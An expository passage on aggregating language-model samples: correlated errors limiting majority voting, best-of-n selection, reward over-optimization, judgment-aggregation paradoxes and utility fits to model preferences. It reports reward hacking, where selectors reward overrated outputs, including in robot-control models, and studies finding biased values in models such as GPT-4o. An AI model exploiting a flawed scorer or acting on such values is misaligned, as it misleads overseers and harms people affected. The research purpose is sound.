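Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured both kinds of dependence. Fifteen open models gave 2.51 million answers to 529 Fermi problems, which call for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. The researchers measured each error in powers of ten and split it into three parts: the model's overall bias, its average error on that problem beyond that bias, and the deviation of the individual sample.

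On any one problem, the deviations of samples from the same run were almost uncorrelated (−0.010 to 0.032), but across problems, the errors of two samples from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. Thirty samples were therefore equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 samples reduced the error by 1.7% for the median model and by 5.4% at most. If each sample had been as likely to be too high as too low on every problem, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

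Adding randomness by raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 in four of the models increased the spread of their answers more than fourfold. The error of the average changed by only about 1%, because the answers spread out around the same wrong value.

These numbers depend on the models and the questions. The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters and ran with their reasoning modes switched off, so the results may not carry over to the strongest current systems. On a set of 15 questions about counting objects in containers, the correlation was lower, at 0.73, and one model reduced its error by 21.7%.

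An effective sample size is also, by itself, a poor guide to how accurate a majority vote will be. Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time on half the questions and 60% of the time on the other half. Across questions, the correlation between samples' correctness is 0.12, so any number of samples is equivalent to at most 8.3 independent ones. Yet a majority vote with enough samples gets every question right, because the right answer is the most common one on each.

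### Agreement as a guide to accuracy

If several independent witnesses tell the same story, it is probably true. Agreement among samples of one model is weaker evidence, since a shared bias can produce it too.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond and the AIME maths competition. The share of samples behind each winning answer correlated positively with whether that answer was right in every comparison, but the rank correlations ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59.

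The largest model, GPT-4.1, had the highest agreement on GPQA and the weakest link between agreement and accuracy. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of the GPQA results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini was prompted to reason step by step, 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Many of GPT-4.1's errors also persisted when the prompt changed. On 28% of the questions, it was confidently wrong for every participant who tested it, even though they had written their own prompts. Some of these apparent errors may be due to faults in the answer key.

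GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, and newer models can behave very differently. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 77 questions from the American law-school admission test. GPT-5 gave the same answer in all five samples on 97.4% of the questions, and its accuracy was also 97.4%, with or without voting. Agreement was a good sign that an answer was right, because nearly all of GPT-5's answers were right, but it couldn't help find the remaining errors if, as the paper reports, they recurred in all five samples. Errors can't have recurred this way for every strong model in the study, since voting corrected two of Claude Opus 4's answers. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's answers and made no correct answer wrong.

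The form of the question also matters. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found more agreement on wrong answers on GPQA than on AIME, and no simple sign that difficulty alone explained the difference. This may be partly because wrong answers can vary more on AIME, where an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

Discussion can create agreement without improving accuracy. Fortuna and Bertalanič let samples of the same model see one another's answers and revise their own over two further rounds. In pools of five, the spread of answers fell by 93%, but the average error on each problem barely changed. Revising without seeing any other answers improved accuracy at least as much as discussion did. If a harness let its five samples discuss the old file, all five might vote to delete it without deletion being any more likely to be the right choice.

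### What a vote leaves fixed

A vote averages out only what differs between the samples. Samples from the same prompt differ in their random draws but share the wording, the order of the options and the accompanying documents. A prompt that calls the file "obsolete" may push all five replies towards deletion, much as a leading question can push a whole crowd the same way. Taking more samples makes the result more stable but does not remove the effect of the framing.

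Ding tested this by shuffling the options of 48 GPQA questions and drawing 50 samples for each order. If the vote depended only on the content of the options, the same answer should usually have won under every order. It did so for only 35% of the questions with GPT-4.1 mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. Both models chose the option in position D about 15% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from an even split.

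Varying the wording can average out its effect. Let W be the variance between wordings and S the variance within one. With N samples spread evenly over K randomly chosen wordings, the variance of the average is

W/K + S/N

If the variance between wordings (W) is 0.1 and the variance between samples of the same wording (S) is 0.9, the average of thirty samples of one wording has a variance of 0.13, of which 0.1 comes from the wording. Spreading the thirty samples evenly over six wordings reduces the variance to about 0.047 for roughly the same compute, but it doesn't remove any bias that the model shows under every wording.

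Changing the prompt can also make the individual samples worse. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried to diversify the votes of a system competing in AIMO 3, an AI competition with 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The system sampled gpt-oss-120b eight times per problem and took a weighted vote. Some samples used the original prompt, and others were told to try small cases first, work backwards or classify the problem before solving it. Mixtures with five, three and two samples using the original prompt scored 40, 40 and 38. When all eight samples used the original prompt, the system averaged 39.3 over 21 runs.

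Nitarach concludes that more diversity makes performance worse. The evidence is too weak to support that, because each mixture has only one score and the unchanged system's scores ranged from 34 to 42. The results do show no obvious gain from diversity. The new strategies may simply have been weaker, since eight copies of each scored 37, 39 and 36.

Nitarach also argues that the samples had no correlation left to remove, and reports negative correlations on every problem where the formula could be applied. These values can't show whether the errors were independent, because the formula compares the results on each problem with a success rate calculated from those same results. It therefore always gives −1/(N − 1), whatever the data. For eight samples that is −0.143, which matches the value in the paper.

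### When different models vote

Adding other models to the vote brings in systems that were trained differently and sometimes make different mistakes. In the Fermi study, errors from two different models had a correlation of 0.591, compared with 0.906 for two samples of the same model. Thirty answers would be equivalent to 1.65 independent ones at the lower correlation and 1.1 at the higher. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with the average of their separate pools. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a pool drawn from the single most accurate model.

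Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much the same with larger commercial and open models. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 67.5% for its average member and 71.8% for its best. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. A panel can still be useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best, since finding out requires questions with known answers.

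Agreement between different models is also weaker evidence of correctness than it would be if their errors were independent. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456. In a small test, Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 46 questions. Both models got 14 wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those.

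Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. The comparison favours people because the "correct" label for each item was the majority choice of 100 annotators from the same pool, so an error that most of them made would count as correct.

### Comparing like with like

A fair comparison between models and people matches the number of answers and the number of sources.

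| Output from the model or models | Fair human comparison |
|---|---|
| One sample | One person answering once |
| A vote over samples of one model | One person answering repeatedly, with little memory of earlier answers |
| A vote over several models | A group of people answering separately |

Suppose a person and a model would each choose to delete an old file 60% of the time. They are equally steady when each answers once, but if a harness takes the majority vote of 101 samples from the model, the model appears much steadier than the person. A majority vote of 101 answers from the person would be just as steady if the person could think afresh each time.

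Human consistency is hard to test because someone asked the same question a minute later may repeat the first answer from memory. Each casino player's guesses were much more alike when entered in one sitting than when entered weeks apart. A fair comparison of repeatability would either give people enough time to forget or let the model see its earlier replies.

The mismatch can also go the other way. Each of Kohli's models gave a single judgement per item, and the answer key was a vote of 100 people. The models disagreed with that key on 28–36% of the items. To tell whether they were worse than people at the task, we would need to know how often a single annotator disagreed with the key.

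## Best-of-n: when a selector supplies the consistency

Best-of-n returns whichever sample a selector scores highest, so it can return an answer that the model almost never gives, whereas a majority vote returns the answer the model gives most often. Both methods can make a system's output repeatable, but with best-of-n the output depends on the selector as well as the model.

### The procedure

Best-of-n takes three steps, as described by Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*:

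1. Draw n independent samples from the model for one prompt.
2. Give each sample a score. The selector that does this may be a set of tests, a scoring network or another language model.
3. Return the sample with the highest score.

The procedure never has to check whether two answers are the same, so unlike voting it works for essays and long programs.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability of each output. Let F(y) be the probability that a single sample scores no higher than output y, and let G(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs have the same score, best-of-n returns y with probability

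P_n(y) = F(y)^n − G(y)^n

F(y)^n is the probability that none of the n samples scores higher than y. Subtracting G(y)^n removes the cases in which every sample scores lower than y, which means y was never sampled.

Suppose the file agent's model answers "delete" with probability 0.6, "keep" with probability 0.2, and "move to archive" with probability 0.2. A cautious engineer might write a selector that scores archiving highest, then keeping, then deleting. An engineer short of disk space might reverse the order.

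| Answer | One sample | Vote of five | Best of five, cautious selector | Best of five, space-saving selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 60% | 77% | 8% | 99% |
| Keep | 20% | 12% | 25% | 1% |
| Move to archive | 20% | 12% | 67% | under 0.1% |

The systems in the last two columns use the same model and the same number of samples, yet one almost always deletes the file and the other rarely does.

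### Rare outputs and pass@k

If an output has probability q, all n samples miss it with probability (1 − q)^n, so it appears at least once with probability

1 − (1 − q)^n

If a model gives a particular output 1% of the time, that output has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples and a 99.3% chance in 500. If the selector scores it highest, best-of-n returns it whenever it appears. A system that draws 500 samples would then return the same output almost every time, although 99% of single samples from its model are different. A majority vote would almost never choose an output this rare.

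The same formula gives pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples solves a problem. Researchers estimate it by drawing a larger number of samples, N, and counting the correct ones, c. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, uses the estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

The fraction is the share of k-sized subsets of the N samples that contain no correct sample. If one sample in ten is correct, half of the possible sets of five include it, so pass@5 is 50%. Putting the observed success rate of 1/10 into the earlier formula gives only 41%, and the Codex paper shows that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k. Both methods assume independent samples. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against applying the estimate to the test cases of a single program, since test cases are not separate attempts.

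Pass@k is the success rate that best-of-k would have with a perfect selector. Ma and Zhang found that at least one of 16 samples was right on 87.7% of problems, which is a pass@16 of 87.7%.

### How far best-of-n moves from the model

Researchers often measure the distance between best-of-n and the model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(y) is the probability that a single sample gives y, this is the average of log(P_n(y) / P(y)) over the outputs that best-of-n returns. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For any selector that gives every output a different score, the divergence is at most

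log n − (n − 1)/n

The bound follows from ranks alone. An output's rank u is the share of samples that score below it. When each output is very improbable, the rank of a single sample is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so its density is about 1. The highest of n ranks is below u with probability u^n, so its density is n u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of log(n u^(n−1)) over the winning rank, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the bound is log n − (n − 1)/n.

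For n = 16, the bound is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats, so the outputs that best-of-16 returns are at most about six times as likely as they were under the model, on a geometric average. No single output can become more than 16 times as likely, because best-of-16 can return an output only if one of its 16 draws produces it. The distance grows slowly with n, reaching at most 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples.

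Many earlier papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the harness draws. The formula is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to come up twice among the n samples, which is usually true of long texts.

The bound is 1.8 nats whether a selector picks the safest of 16 outputs or the most harmful, so it doesn't measure whether the change is an improvement. A modest divergence can also accompany a large change in behaviour. For example, best-of-16 can raise the probability of a dangerous action from 1% to 15%. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning, which changes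 the model's weights, diverged much further from the original model than best-of-n did for a similar improvement.

### Where the selector's preference comes from

For code, the selector is often a set of unit tests, which run a program and check its results. The preference comes from whoever wrote the tests. Every program that passes gets the same score, so the harness needs another rule to choose among them, such as taking the first. Two runs will therefore return programs that agree on the tested inputs but may differ on everything else.

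Some wrong programs also pass the tests. Suppose each sample has a 10% chance of being right and a 5% chance of being wrong but passing. A harness that keeps sampling until something passes will return a right program 67% of the time, and more computation can't raise that rate. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this ceiling on two coding benchmarks with limited tests. When they accounted for the harm done by wrong programs that pass, the best number of attempts was often below ten. They conclude that a weak model can't match a sufficiently strong one by resampling. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models' wrong outputs pass fixed checks more often. The two findings are compatible because a stronger model also produces fewer wrong outputs.

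A reward model is a network that gives each output a numerical score. Developers usually train it on pairs of outputs, each labeled with the one people preferred. Its scores depend on both those people's choices and how the network extends them to outputs that nobody compared.

Another language model can act as a judge, with preferences that come from its own training and from the instructions in the grading prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but choosing by them captured only 21.0% of the improvement a perfect selector would have made over a random choice. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt. Within a single prompt,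 the correlation was only 0.27.

The judge also gave equal scores in 67% of the comparisons between two responses. A tie leaves the choice to chance or to the order of the samples, so the model's own variation reappears in the selected response. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%.

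*Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of judges for AI research agents, found that judges were less accurate at picking the best of several attempts than at judging one pair, especially when they had to compare long records of how the agents worked. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) found that judges ranked right answers above wrong ones much less reliably when the generating model rarely produced right answers. Those are the cases where a good selector would add the most.

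A model can also judge its own samples. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) includes scores derived from the generating model in its general account of best-of-n. The preference then comes from the same weights as the samples, but through a different prompt. If the model recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them, selection can return answers that it rarely gives in a single sample. But it may also miss the same mistake when judging that it missed when writing. Majority voting can be seen as a simple version of this method, in which each sample's score is the number of samples that share its final answer.

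*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that adding judges can make a system more likely to accept wrong answers if the judges share blind spots. This follows from Condorcet's theorem when each judge is more likely than not to accept a particular wrong answer.

### Over-optimizing an imperfect scorer

Drawing more samples gives best-of-n more chances to find a good output, but also more chances to find one the selector scores too highly. Beyond some number of samples, the quality of the chosen output can fall while its score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking. In best-of-n it can happen without any intent to deceive, because the model samples as usual and the selector chooses the outputs it has overrated.

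Suppose a model gives a right answer with probability 0.30, an ordinary wrong answer with probability 0.69 and a strange wrong answer with probability 0.01. The selector ranks the right answer above the ordinary wrong one, but it scores the strange answer highest.

| Samples | Returns the right answer | Returns the strange answer | Two separate runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% | 57% |
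| 10 | 88% | 10% | 78% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% | 54% |
| 500 | 1% | 99% | 99% |

Accuracy peaks at ten samples and then falls sharply. Repeatability rises at first, falls while the selector's picks are split between the right answer and the strange one, and rises again once it mostly picks the strange one. An engineer who checked the selector on a few dozen ordinary samples might never see the flaw.

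Huang and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the shortfall of best-of-n compared with a good way of answering is at most

C/n + ε√n

C is larger when the model rarely produces good outputs, and ε is the selector's typical error on the model's ordinary samples. As n grows, the first term shrinks and the second increases. The same analysis also constructs cases in which the loss does grow with n. In its GSM8K experiments, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern.

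Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this effect in 2022. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. They called its scores "gold" and used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these pairs, and then used the smaller models to select outputs from a language model. The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, it followed

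R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the selector. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger selectors trained on more comparisons did better.

For true quality to fall, the selector's errors must be especially large among the outputs it scores highest; random error alone does not explain the fall. Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-n to an auction in which the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value, a problem known as the winner's curse. But if the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of the winner's apparent advantage is still real on average, so true quality still rises, though more slowly than the score.

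Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe when this happens for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose that right answers have normally distributed scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, accuracy first rises and then falls. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

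n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. If the larger standard deviation is 1.25 instead, n* is about 3,000. A small change in the spread of the scores can therefore determine whether over-optimization matters in practice.

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 2,878 problem-model pairs, with 10,000 responses for each. Pass@n rose quickly, but best-of-n with current reward models often improved more slowly, levelled off or got worse. Right answers had higher average scores, and wrong answers often had a wider spread of scores, as the theory requires. The models that generated the responses included older ones such as Pythia-12B, so the results may not show how often the problem affects the strongest current systems.

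Training the selector on more data delays the decline, but the benefit grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, selectors of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. The selectors were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the improvement by only 40%. For the smallest selector, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

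A harness can also select less aggressively with soft best-of-n, which picks a sample at random but favors higher scores, so a single inflated score does not always win. Khalaf and colleagues tried this on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a selector they had deliberately made wrong for only the top-scoring responses. Even when just the top 5% were affected, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen setting gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with around 50 or more samples. Finding that setting requires some true scores or a good substitute for them. Huang and colleagues propose another cautious method, which keeps quality above a guaranteed level however many samples the harness draws.

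An imperfect selector often still helps with a few dozen samples. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used two open models as judges on open-ended questions. The responses they chose beat a single response in all 32 settings, and the average gain grew from 7.8 points with four samples to 17.2 with 40.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested selection on models that control robots. Across all 60 cases, increasing the number of candidate actions from one to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% with flawed selectors and to 49.8% with a perfect one. Safety violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the flawed selectors and to 4.5% with the perfect one. The flawed selectors therefore achieved about half of the perfect selector's gain in safe completion but only about a fifth of its reduction in violations.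 In one group of tasks chosen to show reward hacking, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75.

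## Why stable answers to single questions can still contradict one another

An agent usually must answer several connected questions before it acts. A harness that takes a separate majority vote on each question can produce contradictory answers, even if every sample was internally consistent.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose the disk-tidying agent may delete a file only if the file is a duplicate (P) and nobody has opened it for a year (Q). The harness draws three samples, and each contains answers on P, on Q and on whether both are true.

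| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Sample 2 | yes | no | no |
| Sample 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each sample is consistent, but the majority accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q". No sample contains that combination of answers.

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces the modern version to a 1986 paper on courts by Kornhauser and Sager, and earlier versions to 1952 and 1922. In the usual legal example, most judges find that there was a valid contract and most find that the defendant broke it, but most also find the defendant not liable.

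Drawing more samples can make the contradiction more likely. Suppose the model gives each of the three answer sets above with probability one third. The majorities then contradict each other whenever no single set gets more than half the votes. This happens 22% of the time with three samples, 88% with 25 and more than 99% with 101. With many samples, repeating the vote almost always gives the same three majority answers, but these contradict each other, which the model's answers in a single run never do. Putting the three questions in separate prompts doesn't help if the model gives each answer with the same probability as before, because the votes then settle on the same three majorities.

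This problem arises only with three or more propositions. Any two majorities of the same samples overlap, so at least one sample accepts both winning propositions. If that sample is consistent, the two propositions can't contradict each other. But three majorities may have no sample in common. The general condition for safe majority voting is the median property, which *Judgment aggregation in non-classical logics* (2017) discusses. It holds when every inconsistent set of the propositions contains two that contradict each other. It fails here because any two of P, Q and "not both" are consistent, but all three together are not.

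The dilemma also can't arise if more than half of a model's samples give the same complete set of answers, since that set then supplies the majority answer to every question.

### Condorcet cycles

Majority votes on preferences can go wrong in the same way. Suppose three samples rank the options for a file as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | delete | archive | keep |
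| Sample 2 | archive | keep | delete |
| Sample 3 | keep | delete | archive |

Two of the three samples prefer deleting to archiving, two prefer archiving to keeping, and two prefer keeping to deleting. The majority's preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle, even though each sample has a clear ranking.

If the harness compares the options in a knockout, the order of the comparisons determines what happens to the file, because the option that enters last wins. If deleting is first compared with archiving, deleting wins and then loses to keeping. If archiving is first compared with keeping, archiving wins and then loses to deleting.

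*A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) treats the cycle and the discursive dilemma as one problem. It counts each comparison, such as "deleting is better than archiving", as a proposition, and connects these propositions by the rule that preferences must not run in a circle.

### The impossibility result

A different voting rule might seem to offer a way out. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no rule of a very broad kind can. They consider a group of at least two members whose questions include P, Q and "P and Q", and they ask for a rule that meets three conditions:

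- **Universal domain:** the rule accepts any combination of members' answers, as long as each member's own answers are consistent and complete and include everything that follows from them.
- **Anonymity:** the rule treats the members alike, so swapping two members' answers changes nothing.
- **Systematicity:** the rule treats the propositions alike. The group's answer on each one depends only on the members' answers to that proposition, and in the same way for all of them.

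Any rule that meets all three conditions can give the group a set of answers that is inconsistent, is incomplete, or leaves out something that follows from the others. The theorem covers majority voting, unanimity and any fixed threshold in between.

The theorem applies to a harness if each sample counts as a member. A harness that votes question by question has no guarantee of consistency, however many samples it draws. The theorem doesn't show that contradictions are common, and a particular model may never produce the combinations of answers that cause them, in which case majority voting works well.

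### Ways out and what they cost

Every way of avoiding the dilemma gives up one of List and Pettit's conditions or leaves some questions unanswered. These are the results for the three samples about P and Q:

| Rule | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on every question | yes | yes | no |
| Vote on P and Q separately, then infer whether both hold | yes | yes | yes |
| Vote on "P and Q", then on P, then infer Q | yes | no | no |
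| Vote on whole answer sets | three-way tie | three-way tie | three-way tie |
| Require more than two thirds | undecided | undecided | undecided |

*Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) defines the premise-based procedure as taking majority votes on the premises and inferring the conclusion from the results. This gives the harness reasons that support its decision, but it can override the samples' own conclusions. In an example from List and Pettit, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the plan. But each condition wins by two votes to one, so the procedure approves the plan. An agent using this procedure could likewise delete a file that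 every sample would have kept.

Someone also has to decide which propositions are premises. That is easy when a written policy lists the conditions for deletion, but people often disagree about which claims should determine the others.

The harness can vote on complete sets of answers and return the most common set. That set is consistent if the samples are, and *Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation* (2018) studies rules that also return whole consistent sets. But the votes spread out quickly as the number of questions grows. If a model gives its usual answer 90% of the time on each of ten independent questions, it gives all ten usual answers together only 35% of the time. With 20 questions the figure is 12%, and a handful of samples may all differ.

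The harness can settle the questions in a fixed order and let each result constrain the later ones. An agent that records its decisions already does something like this. List and Pettit give the example of a party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September it must decide whether to cut spending elsewhere, and its earlier votes may commit it to an answer that most members reject. In the file example, voting on P and then Q leads to deleting the file, while voting on "P and Q" first leads to keeping it, so whoever writes the list of questions may determine the outcome without meaning to.

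Requiring a larger majority can prevent these contradictions. With k propositions, a threshold above (k − 1)/k ensures that at least one sample accepts everything the group accepts, so the accepted propositions can't contradict each other. For three propositions, more than two thirds of the samples must agree. But with a threshold this high, many questions get no answer, and an agent still has to do something with the file.

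List and Pettit also consider giving one member authority over all the answers. A harness could do this by taking every answer from a single sample, but it would lose the steadiness that voting was meant to provide.

No published experiment appears to have measured how often question-by-question voting over a language model's samples produces the discursive dilemma, or compared these remedies on such samples. The theory shows that the contradiction can occur, but not how often. An engineer could measure this by repeatedly sampling a model's answers to the full set of questions and checking whether the majority answers are logically consistent with one another.

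### Fitting a utility function to repeated choices

Researchers have done much more work on whether a model's preferences fit together. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", to see whether each model's choices fit a utility function. Such a function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the model prefers.

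Their method has four steps:

1. Show the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and tell it to reply with only one letter.
2. Put each prompt to the model ten times at temperature 1, and do the same with the outcomes in the opposite order.
3. Combine the replies into one probability that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y.
4. Fit a utility function to these probabilities and test it on pairs left out of the fit.

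The fit uses a Thurstonian model, which treats each outcome's utility as a normally distributed random number. If outcome x has mean utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 76% of the time.

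Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more decisive preferences and that a utility function predicted their choices more accurately. The probability of a preference cycle among three outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions, reworded them, relabelled the options or placed them after long passages of code. The fits also revealed some disturbing values. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

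### Why this coherence belongs to pooled answers

The fitted utilities describe the pooled answers and may not describe any single run. The accuracy test converts each pair's probability into one preferred outcome, much as a majority vote does. If the model chooses x over y in 60% of its replies, a utility function that ranks x higher is scored as correct on that pair, even though 40% of the replies chose y.

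Pooling can also remove cycles. Suppose a model prefers x to y with probability 0.7, y to z with probability 0.7, and x to z with probability 0.85. One reply to each question produces a cycle 15% of the time. Taking the majority of 21 replies to each question reduces this to less than 0.1%.

But the low cycle rates reflect real tendencies in the models' answer distributions. If a model flipped a coin for every pair, a quarter of all trios would form cycles, and majority votes over those flips would form them just as often. The largest models were also the most decisive, so their single replies probably match their pooled ones more closely than in this example.

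The order of the options is a harder problem. GPT-4o picked option A when A was $3,000 and B was a car, and again when the two were swapped. Pooling the two orders gives a preference of exactly 50–50, although the model answered "A" every time. When the sum was $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when it was $1,000, it chose the car. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always picking the same letter is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. They support this by showing that averaging over both orders makes the utility functions predict much better.

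Averaging would also improve the predictions if the model had a bias towards one position. Such a bias would change close choices but not clear ones, as in the example with the car. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), a study of choices between hotel rooms, treats order effects as a bias that undermines any estimate of what a model values. The smallest Llama model it tested always picked the first option, which looks more like a bias than indifference, while GPT-4o showed little or no order effect. The distinction between bias and indifference hardly matters for an agent that asks each question once, in one order, because it will act on whichever option the order favours, and the indifference that appears when both orders are averaged won't show in its behaviour.

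A model can also fit a ranking without following it reliably. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) counts a model's choices among seven moral principles as following a fixed order if, for each of the 21 pairs, the model picks the higher-ranked principle with at least some minimum probability. The weakest version sets that minimum at one half. A model that picked the higher-ranked principle 51% of the time on every pair would pass, but if its answers were independent, fewer than one in a million runs through all 21 pairs would match the whole order.

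### Replications and criticisms

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome: political policies, and lives saved grouped by religion, by country and by animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every case, so the pooled preferences are easy to reproduce.

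The researchers then tested whether the preferences affected the quality of the models' work. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an imaginary competition, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Judges compared texts written for outcomes the model ranked high with those written for outcomes it ranked low, without knowing which was which. The texts for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons, indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do their best raised the win rate to 76.8%, so the judges could detect better work.

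The result is evidence against coherence of purpose, at least for these preferences and tasks, but it doesn't show that the utilities never affect behaviour. In the 2025 study, the largest models gave their highest-utility answer to more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. But those questions asked the models to choose, while the competition tested whether they would work harder for an outcome they had ranked highly. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models of 2026.

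Another criticism is that one ranking may not describe a model at all. Suppose the model follows the three file rankings from the Condorcet example, but with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. It then prefers deleting to archiving 80% of the time, archiving to keeping 80% of the time, and deleting to keeping 60% of the time. These majorities form a ranking with no cycle, and a utility function would predict all three majorities, but the model follows a different ranking in 40% of runs.

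The probabilities give this away. If the model had one ranking and made random errors, it should prefer deleting to keeping at least as reliably as it makes the two smaller comparisons. This condition is strong stochastic transitivity. When p_ij and p_jk are both at least one half, it requires

p_ik ≥ max(p_ij, p_jk)

Here the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 0.8. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations in every model and dataset it tested, and concluded that no single ranking with identical, independent noise could explain them.

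That conclusion doesn't necessarily refute the fits in *Utility Engineering*, which allow some outcomes to have noisier utilities than others. For example, mean utilities of 2, 0 and −1 with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 10 give a probability of 0.92 for preferring the first outcome to the second, 0.54 for the second to the third, and 0.62 for the first to the third. These probabilities break the condition even though there is only one ranking. A third probability lower than both of the others, as in the file example, would be stronger evidence for several rankings, because even this more flexible model can't produce it.

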